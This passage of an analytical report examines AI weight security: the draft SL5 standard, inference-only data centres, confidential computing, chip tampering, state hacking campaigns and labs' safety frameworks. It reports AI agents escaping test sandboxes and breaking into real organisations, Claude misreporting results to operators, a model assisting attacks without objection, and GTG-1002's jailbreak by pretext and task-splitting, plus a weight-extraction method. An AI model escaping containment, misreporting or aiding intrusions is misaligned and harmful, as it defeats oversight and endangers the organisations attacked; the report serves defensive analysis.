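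Thiergart and colleagues design for a lab that is close to automating its own research. They argue that a model may by then be worth more for its research inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. The protected network therefore serves no customers and has no link to the internet. It contains even more isolated areas, called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Models can run research experiments on the rest of the network, but only approved and digitally signed code may run in an enclave. The design does not protect a copy of the model that serves the public from another data centre.

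Everything on this network sits in what the standard calls Red Zones, which follow the American rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. The standard forbids wireless devices, and also windows unless a safety code requires them. The shielded racks around the enclaves' machines have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. Much of this would be hard to add to an ordinary data centre that has already been built.

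### Three controls from the standard

The first example, PE-2(3), allows only staff at the highest of the standard's five sensitivity levels to enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including outside technicians and staff at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

The staff time this rule requires depends on how often someone has to go in. Suppose a data centre needs ten repairs a day, each lasting two hours, and two top-level employees accompany every technician. Escorting would then take 40 staff hours a day, or five full-time employees. Researchers are a bigger problem, because the standard puts every place with access to the protected network in a Red Zone and reserves the top sensitivity level for people in charge of the weights. Read literally, the draft would require most researchers to work under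 escort at their own desks, unless the lab gave them all the top level.

The second control, SC-49, concerns AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. An ordinary host computer sends the accelerator data and instructions, and an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. SC-49 requires the accelerator to block such access, even when the request comes from an administrator. The manufacturer has to build this feature into the circuits, so labs need to require it in their purchase contracts while the chip is still being designed, then test a sample before accepting delivery.

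The third control, SC-7(10), is a physical egress limit on each Weight Enclave, low enough to make theft of the weights impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under this limit. The lab can delete a model's written reasoning before sending out the answer, combine many results into one summary, or have the protected model write a brief plan for an experiment that less capable models carry out outside the enclave. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output, and the standard doesn't yet specify a number.

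### Questions the standard leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for SL5. A lab can ask applicants to fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, interview their references and repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months, but it can't search classified records. The standard requires two people for sensitive actions partly to compensate for this.

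They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. The standard keeps all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and sends suspicious material to human reviewers. But Thiergart and colleagues say the best current detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If so, the separate area may only delay poisoned data.

In version 0.1, the company's own security chief or site manager decides whether a building meets the standard. Government agencies accredit the rooms on which the Red Zones are based, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides comparable assurance. A security chief whose employer wants to start a training run next week has a reason to be lenient. An outside inspector would be better, at least until companies have some experience with the rules.

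### A data centre that only runs models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses a smaller problem by proposing SL5 facilities that run finished models but don't train them. It says operators could build these facilities today with proven technologies, two years after RAND judged SL5 as a whole impossible for the time being. The two conclusions are compatible because the new facilities give up much of what a normal AI service offers. They have limited connections, their software stays fixed, and very few people can enter.

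The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and joins them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. In a typical diode, one end of an optical fibre has a transmitter and no receiver, so an intruder can't send data back by changing the software. A model still has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs at least one link in each direction. The outgoing link could carry stolen weights as well as answers, so the operator also has to control what goes through it.

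Part of that control comes from formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. A proof about a filter covers every possible message, including one that breaks the filter but that testers could miss after trying a million others. However, the proof covers only what the specification describes, so proving that a filter never passes more than 1,000 bytes a second does not rule out a leak through the power supply. Proofs are also much easier for small, fixed systems, which is one reason the RAND design keeps features to a minimum.

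RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and trial projects. A defence ministry that uses a fixed model to analyse documents could probably work within the restrictions, but a company that updates its chatbot every week and serves millions of people could not. The centres also would not protect a model during training, so a spy might steal the weights before they reached the centre.

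### NIST's draft for AI data centres

Most AI data centres will never meet SL5, but they still need security rules. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026; NIST draft SP 800-239) concludes that no established standards exist specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys several of the most widely used general standards, including SP 800-53, to find where their assumptions fail for AI systems.

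Guo and Tomlinson build on NIST's work on scientific supercomputers to divide an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone handles logins and customers' requests. The computing zone trains and runs models, the storage zone holds the data, and administrators control everything from the management zone. A lab can use these zones to decide where to put its controls. For example, limits on incoming and outgoing data belong in the access zone, because that is where the data centre connects to the outside world.

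The management zone deserves special attention because of the baseboard management controller, a small chip on each server's main board. Administrators use it to restart and repair the machine remotely, and it works independently of the operating system. An attacker who takes over the chip may be able to install malicious firmware, the basic software that starts the machine. This firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The draft recommends hardware that checks the firmware before running it.

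It also recommends zero trust, in which the system checks every user, device and program at each request, even inside the company's network. Larkmoor's intruder could connect to the research cluster with a forgotten backup account that nobody had to approve. Zero trust would have made that harder, though a valid account on an approved laptop might still have passed the checks.

The draft covers only the computing environment, which is narrower than its title suggests. NIST leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff, and the wider handling of suppliers to a separate project. The draft doesn't sort its advice by grade of attacker, so a lab can't use it to tell which measures would stop a crime syndicate and which would stop a state. It is groundwork for later guidelines and imposes no rules. Guo and Tomlinson took comments on it until 25 September 2026.

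### What confidential computing leaves exposed

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. It depends on a secret key that the manufacturer puts in the chip. When the chip starts, it measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a protected key. The lab sends the chip the weights' decryption key only if the signed result matches the one it expects. The chip then decrypts the weights in a part of its memory that the host computer can't read.

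RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for large-scale use. It is a strong defence against a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that current versions cannot be expected to survive sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

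The weights are only as safe as the parts that the system trusts, which can include the processor, the accelerator, their firmware and the factory's signing keys. If the system trusted 20 such parts and a state had a 2% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others, it would have about a 33% chance of breaking at least one. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still rely on the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks. The threat models for commercial products also exclude physical attacks, which a state could carry out by planting an employee in the data centre.

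The chip can also leak the weights while running only approved code. Running a language model mostly involves multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. If a hacked host can choose the list and see the result, it can send a one followed by zeros and get back the first column of the table. It can then move the one to the second place to get the second column, and continue until it has copied every table in the model.

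The SL5 Standard mentions two possible remedies. In one, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. In the other, the lab combines many steps into one larger program and verifies that it doesn't leak the weights, either alone or together with other such programs. The second remedy doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it complicates the lab's software. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that either will work for every job a lab needs to run, including training and research on the inner workings of models.

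*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical solution, a sealed device called the secure weight module. It would store the weights, do all the computing itself, accept only a few simple commands and run no general-purpose software. It resembles the special devices RAND called for in 2024. An encryption key fits on one small chip, but terabytes of weights need the memory of many accelerators, so the sealed part would have to be far bigger than one that protects a key. It would also need power, cooling and repairs, which all make it harder to seal.

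### Chips from many countries

Sealing a device doesn't help if somebody tampered with the chip before the lab bought it. Guo and Tomlinson note that data centre components come from all over the world, and that states try to plant backdoors in them. Demand for AI hardware has increased this risk by shortening development times and concentrating production. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could get around every other protection in their standard.

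The lab can inspect what it receives, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. Suppose it buys 30,000 accelerator chips and an attacker has altered 30 of them. If the lab inspects 300 at random, and its inspectors always recognise an altered chip, it has about a 26% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has altered only one chip, the chance is 1%. Random checks are therefore more likely to catch widespread tampering than to catch a careful operation against one customer. The lab could improve its odds by hiding from its suppliers which chips will go into the most sensitive machines.

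Buying from several companies also helps. Where the protected network connects two buildings, the SL5 Standard requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so a backdoor in one does not expose the data. A lab can't easily do the same with leading accelerators, because few companies make them. The US government has a programme of trusted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only if they work under a government contract.

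### Training in several places at once

Labs increasingly want to train one model in several data centres, because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, links distant sites with its own fibre-optic cables so they can work on the same model almost in real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Attackers can try to intercept or alter the data on these links. Good encryption makes this much harder, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough against a state.

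The link also undermines the limit on outgoing data. In the simplest form of shared training, each site regularly sends the others a correction for every weight in the model. A full set of corrections contains as many numbers as the model itself, so any speed cap that lets a site send the set in ten seconds also lets an attacker send out a complete copy of the weights in about the same time.

The SL5 Standard therefore keeps each Weight Enclave in one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange their corrections by courier once a day, which would be 8,640 times less often than if they did so every ten seconds. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be impossible under this rule.

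A lab that wants to train at SL5 needs a single site with enough power for the whole run, and it has to choose that site years before it knows how large the run will be. It might not need a single site if researchers find training methods that require far less communication.

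## Keeping the threat model current

RAND's attacker scores describe what was feasible in 2024, but some controls that labs base on them, such as shielded buildings and new chips, take years to prepare. By the time a defence is ready, attackers may have found another method. A lab therefore has to keep revising its threat model and know which events call for an early revision.

### What should trigger a review

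A yearly review is too slow. In May 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cited results implying that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the tasks an attacker can give a model become about seven times longer between yearly reviews.

Some events justify a review straight away:

- A more capable model. Its weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them, so the lab should do the review before training ends.
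- An incident, at the lab or elsewhere. OpenAI changed how it downloads software packages after the Axios attack, which may not have been aimed at OpenAI at all.
- New intelligence about an attacker. Anthropic reports that a suspected Russian group broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and used them to send malware to guests. Researchers stay in hotels during conferences, so a lab should check what its travel laptops do on such networks.
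- A new site or supplier. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed, but any supplier with early access to a model belongs in the threat model.

A new model can also threaten a lab from inside. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Labs therefore have reason to treat their own models as possible insiders, and many of the controls for human insiders also apply to models, such as narrow access and a second person's approval.

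If a review finds new evidence that raises an attack vector's score for amateurs (OC1) from 1 to 2, then under RAND's rule the first defences against that vector move down to SL1, so even the least protected lab needs them. If a score rises from 2 to 4, the defences stay at the same level, but the lab may want to spend more on them or install them sooner.

### Who supplies the evidence

No single source sees a whole state operation:

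| Source | What it sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own monitoring | Attempts on its systems | Intruders who behave like staff |
| Hired hackers | Whether a route into the lab works today | Bribery, threats and other methods they can't legally use |
| Other labs | Attacks on similar targets, and misuse of their models | Attackers who use somebody else's model |
| Cloud and security companies | Break-ins at many customers | What happens inside the lab's offices |
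| Governments | Secret knowledge of foreign services | Details of the lab's systems |

Some state hackers are customers of AI labs, which gives the labs a source of information about attackers that most companies lack. Anthropic, for example, can see what these hackers ask Claude to do, often while the operation is still going on. This doesn't cover models that the hackers download and run themselves.

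A lab should record the date and source of the evidence behind each score, because a reassuring finding can become outdated. In an earlier report, quoted in TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*, Google said it had not observed APTs directly attacking frontier models. By September 2026, Google's researchers had found Chinese groups targeting proprietary models and AI research. The two statements differ slightly in scope, but a lab that had relied on the first should have reassessed it.

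### How GTG-1002 used Claude

The best-documented case of a state group handing most of an intrusion to AI is GTG-1002, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group's attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

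The operators worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate one at a time. A typical intrusion went like this:

1. A human chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, often at several organisations at once.
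3. Claude wrote an attack on a weakness and tested whether it would work. A human approved its use.
4. Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. A human authorised access to the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. A human approved what to take.
6. Claude wrote up the operation, so that another team could continue it.

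Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. If each attack took Claude four hours and the operator ten minutes, one person could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at the same time.

Claude also gave the operators unreliable results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

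A blog post, *Anthropic's AI attack story*, criticizes Anthropic for publishing none of the internet addresses, file fingerprints or logs that security companies usually release. Without them, other defenders can't search their own networks for the group or check Anthropic's account. This criticism is fair, though Anthropic has since published such details for several cases in its September 2026 report. The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much of the skill it supplied. Humans still chose the victims and decided what was worth stealing.

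Anthropic responded to the case by banning the accounts as it found them over ten days, and by warning affected organisations and the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that recognise hacking requests and began building an early-warning system for autonomous attacks. It adjusted the classifiers again after a later study of 832 banned accounts found that high-risk attackers no longer stood out by technical skill, but by how they coordinated AI agents. These changes protect other organisations from people who misuse Claude. Anthropic did not describe any change to the defences around its own weights.

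### State hackers' use of AI in 2026

Anthropic calls the suspected Russian group behind the hotel attacks GTG-20006. It considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which read Microsoft executives' email in 2023 and 2024. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones.

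Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, they rewrote and retested the malware until no product detected it. Other agents registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, while the humans mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Microsoft had independently described the hotel method in July 2026, so part of this case has outside support that GTG-1002 lacks.

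Rewriting malware matters for any lab that relies on software to recognise known malicious files, because a known file may now be out of date within hours of its discovery. Alerts based on behaviour should stay useful for longer, since even rewritten malware has to read stored passwords or send data somewhere.

Google's reports show how quickly attackers' use of AI changed. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI making attackers more productive at tasks such as researching targets and writing malware. By May, Google had seen APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. It had also caught criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, which are typical of code written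 by a chatbot. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second check at login.

In November, Google reported the first system it had seen find and exploit flaws with no human involved. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after each update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Its configuration file contained comments in Russian, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. No public evidence ties it to a government, but Google also found a China-linked group building its own automated attack system, probably for espionage.

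Google thinks such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", since they leave traces that make them easier to detect. A spy who wants to stay inside a lab for a year would not accept that trade today. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

### Can weaker attackers now use state methods?

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its strongest example is a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates. The group set up AI agents to take apart the software of network appliances, guess where the flaws were, and write and test attacks on copies in its own lab. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Criminals have become faster too. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026)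 reports that TeamPCP, the extortion group behind the LiteLLM attack, used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass credential theft in under six hours.

Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases, so they don't show what a typical criminal can do. Many of the Changsha group's finds may also have been worthless, although the group confirmed several in its own lab. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, the monthly average of publicly counted zero-days rose only from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. Google finds that AI helps most with flaws that already have a fix, because the attacker knows where to look.

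AISI's tests measure the models more directly. One simulated network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In the May 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. A second network, "Cooling Tower", simulates industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in AISI's April test, but a newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

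These networks had no defenders, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. An AI lab with a good security team is a much harder target. But the results are from spring 2026, so they are a minimum for what newer models can do.

Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict who uses their best models, but no one can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. An attempt at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, cost an estimated $46, so even RAND's amateur with $1,000 could afford 21 attempts. But GLM-5.2 tended to stall after about 11 of the 32 steps.

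If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, downloadable models would match its spring results between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in the test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

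AI has therefore brought some of the hacking skills of an ordinary state operation (OC4) closer to criminals and small groups. RAND scored bulk access to zero-days at 2 for crime syndicates and 4 for OC4. If results like the Changsha group's become common, the syndicates' score should rise to at least 3. Cheap automation also increases the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, making 60 attempts instead of 20 raises the chance of at least one success from 64% to 95%.

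AI has done much less to bring the rest of OC4 within reach of smaller groups. Of the nine methods that RAND considered feasible only for states, four require physical access and two work through people or pressure on the company. AI can write a spy's messages in fluent English and list staff worth approaching. Google saw one attacker ask a model to identify the exact computer a target used and to find photos of him using it. But someone still has to win an engineer's trust over months or get past the guards at a data centre, and an AI agent can't offer the legal protection that a state gives its own hackers. There is also no public evidence that AI has given small groups the rarest OC5 methods, such as breaking a widely used encryption scheme.

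States also benefit from AI, so the gap between OC3 and OC4 may shrink less than the criminals' progress suggests. A lab can keep RAND's grades, which define attackers by people, time and money, and update the scores for what each grade can do. It should not cut its insider-risk programme to fund better network defences, because a state that finds the network harder to enter has more reason to recruit an insider.

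### What defenders gain from the same tools

Labs can use AI to search their own code for flaws before attackers do. Google's Big Sleep agent finds flaws, and its CodeMender agent fixes them. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from the GTG-1002 case. A lab also has its complete source code and its unreleased models, which an outside attacker normally lacks. In the four to seven months before downloadable models catch up, the lab can find and fix many of the flaws those models would reveal.

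It has to use that time well, because once a flaw is found, engineers still have to write the fix, test it and install it on every machine. AI also creates extra work for defenders. After the makers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared online. Help Net Security reports that they didn't work, but the security community had to check each one.

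John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that defenders who don't adopt AI agents of their own "risk falling behind". Google sells such a product, but his argument is sound for work like sorting alerts and installing updates, where speed matters most. But an agent that can change a lab's defences has the access of a powerful insider, so the lab should limit what the agent can do without approval.

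### One revision at Larkmoor

Larkmoor, the fictional lab, gives its engineers a week to install urgent updates. It has reason to review that rule after Google's report on exploit_agent, because ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes attacks within hours of an update.

Larkmoor's security team first checks how exposed the lab is and finds 30 machines that anyone on the internet can reach. Urgent updates take four days on average to get to them. The team then gives a newly published update and an AI attack tool to its hired hackers, who build a working attack in nine hours. On average, the machines therefore stay vulnerable for more than three and a half days after an attack becomes possible.

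Larkmoor keeps its own score for attacks through recently fixed flaws. It raises the score for opportunistic professionals (OC2) from 2 to 4 and changes the rule so that internet-facing machines must get urgent updates within eight hours or go offline. The team also finds that 18 of the 30 machines don't need to be reachable from the internet, so it disconnects them.

The new rule conflicts with an older one. After the Axios attack, Larkmoor began waiting a day before installing any new package, in case somebody had poisoned it. Larkmoor now exempts urgent fixes for the 12 remaining machines from this wait, but an engineer has to read the changes and try the update on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

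Larkmoor pays for two more on-call engineers, who cost $600,000 a year in total, by cancelling a product that recognises only known malicious files. The Russian group's methods have made that product less useful. A month later the hired hackers try again. They fail on 11 machines but get into a twelfth, which a supplier manages and the new rule didn't cover. Larkmoor then adds the eight-hour limit to the supplier's contract.

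### What governments know and labs don't

Larkmoor could make this revision because Google published its findings. The best evidence about the most capable states is often secret. An intelligence agency may know from an informant or an intercepted call that a foreign service has chosen a particular lab, or even a particular engineer, as a target.

Governments have reasons to withhold information about threats. A precise warning could help a foreign intelligence service work out who betrayed it. An agency that has found a zero-day may also want to use it for its own spying, in which case it won't tell the software's maker or the labs that run the software.

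Public alerts are the simplest way for governments to share what they can release. On 13 November 2026 the FBI published one about ARTEX, a free AI attack tool, describing how attackers use it, the traces it leaves and the steps companies should take. Any lab can act on such an alert without a security clearance. But the first known attacks using ARTEX were in August, more than two months before the alert.

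Companies can also exchange information directly. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative for agencies and companies, and several leading labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. Sharing there is voluntary, and a lab that reports a break-in reveals something embarrassing to its competitors and may give evidence to its opponents in court. It also has to decide what it can disclose about its customers.

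Classified briefings can include more information, but only staff with clearances can attend. A security chief may learn that a supplier is compromised but be unable to tell her engineers why they must disconnect it. Agencies can write a version without the secret details, but this takes time, and the new version may leave out what the engineers need.

Labs also have information that governments want. Before Anthropic reported GTG-1002, the authorities may not have known which organisations the group was attacking through Claude. Labs will have less of this information if state hackers switch to models they run themselves, and exploit_agent already used both self-run models and models run by labs.

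A lab can prepare for government warnings that come without an explanation. It can authorize a few people to disconnect a supplier or suspend an employee's access based only on an agency's warning, limit how long these measures last, and require a review afterwards. The limit and the review matter because the agency could be wrong, and an employee who loses access can't rebut evidence she isn't shown.

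## What the labs have promised and how well they are defended

AI labs keep most of their threat models private but publish some of their conclusions in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards, including security, to a model's dangerous capabilities. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish a framework (Anthropic, 2026), but each developer still decides which attackers it promises to stop.

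### Which attackers Anthropic's ASL-3 covered

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) until 2026. These levels don't correspond to RAND's security levels. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, aiming to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its model weights.

ASL-3 covered attacks by hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It also covered state programmes, but only those using "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", such as phishing emails sent to thousands of companies. It did not cover states that singled out Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider or devising a new kind of attack. It also left out the ten or so non-state groups that Anthropic thought could match a state's resources. In RAND's terms, Anthropic was planning for attackers roughly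 at the level of crime syndicates (OC3), but not for ordinary state operations (OC4).

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed its promise about insiders. The promise had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The promise still covered "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover engineers who worked on those systems, although a foreign intelligence service would probably try to recruit them first.

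Anthropic did have plans for dealing with such people. In October 2024 it listed measures that included making access to the weights temporary and subject to a colleague's approval, planting fake weight files as traps, and regularly sweeping for listening devices. But a company doesn't have to show that its measures would stop an attacker its standard excludes.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these thresholds:

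| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
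| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research much stronger security, and keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic says it hopes to advance the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan doesn't name a RAND level for any of the three thresholds.

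The recommendation of SL4 for automated research seems too weak for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not help users cause a catastrophe, even users backed by "top-tier states". But RAND designed SL4 to stop ordinary state operations, and those states can also mount the top-priority operations (OC5) that call for SL5. A model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

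Sam Bowman of Anthropic argued in *The Checklist* that early transformative AI would need protection from "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks". A commenter replied that this sounded like SL4, which seemed insufficient for something that states would want so much. Anthropic now says the right level of security depends on the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime don't need to treat each other as threats. An international agreement could therefore lower the required level, but only if its members stopped spying on each other.

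Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

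This last argument is less convincing for theft than for misuse. A criminal who can't misuse one company's model can use another's, if it is about as good. A state that can't steal the best model may also steal from a less secure rival, but it then gets a worse model. The leader's security delays the state by as long as the rival is behind, whether that is two months or a year. A developer with a large lead therefore protects the public by securing its weights, even if no other developer does the same.

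The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. The new policy weakens Anthropic's commitments to protect against state attackers less than his criticism might suggest, because the company had never properly defined ASL-4 or the levels above it. But the old policy did require Anthropic to define them or pause.

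Anthropic mostly checks its own progress. It grades itself against public goals and plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions. Outside experts must review the reports only in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply in February 2026. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, gained the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. None of these steps requires anyone to test whether a state could steal the weights.

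### Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Its September 2025 framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Google presents these as minimum levels for the whole field, much as Anthropic later did with its own recommendations.

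OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out which safeguards and security controls would be adequate.

The higher grade became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of its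 test environments. OpenAI made these changes after its own models had broken out of a test, but they also hinder a hacker who has reached the same machines. They would do less to stop a bribed engineer with the right permissions.

Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A foreign state could easily mount an attack that is not commercially practicable to defend against. In August 2025 xAI set its standard at stopping a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. Google and xAI are the clearest about whether they aim to stop OC4 operations, since Google names a security level meant to stop them and xAI's standard leaves them out.

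### What reviewers and intruders found

People who have inspected the labs' security or broken through it provide better evidence of how strong it is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times in December 2026 reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. The report placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels and described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. EconoTimes does not identify the reviewers or explain their methods, so the rating could be based on months of attempted break-ins or on a checklist, which would be much weaker evidence.

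If the grade is right, the vulnerability to states is unsurprising. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so a lab just below it can't be confident of stopping even them. But the grade doesn't show why a lab fell short. One lab could miss SL3 because most of its controls are slightly too weak. Another could store its weights very securely but miss SL3 because its contractors lack security keys, which it could fix in a week.

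Small teams broke into both companies in 2026. The Indian Express reports that in July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They then got into some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had made similar attacks harder.

In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records.

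Neither team is known to have reached any weights, so both break-ins are compatible with a grade near SL3 for weights. They suggest that research secrets are easier to steal than weights. A team of three is far smaller than the 100 people RAND expects in an ordinary state operation, and a state would not have told the company about the break-in afterwards.

Another failure was in monitoring. Anthropic ran 141,006 tests of Claude's hacking abilities on systems that should have had no internet access. Because of an error, Claude got online in a few tests and broke into real organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the first break-ins happened as early as April 2026, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. It checked its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

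Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security specialists would see this as "sloppy". The delay of about three months is roughly twice the time Microsoft took to notice Midnight Blizzard. A company that takes three months to notice attacks coming from its own network could also miss a slow, careful theft of its model weights, though a lab probably monitors the systems that store its weights more closely than its test systems.

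Attackers' tools have improved since most of these incidents. AISI's latest test used a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate internal networks, a dedicated computer for administrators and other protections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

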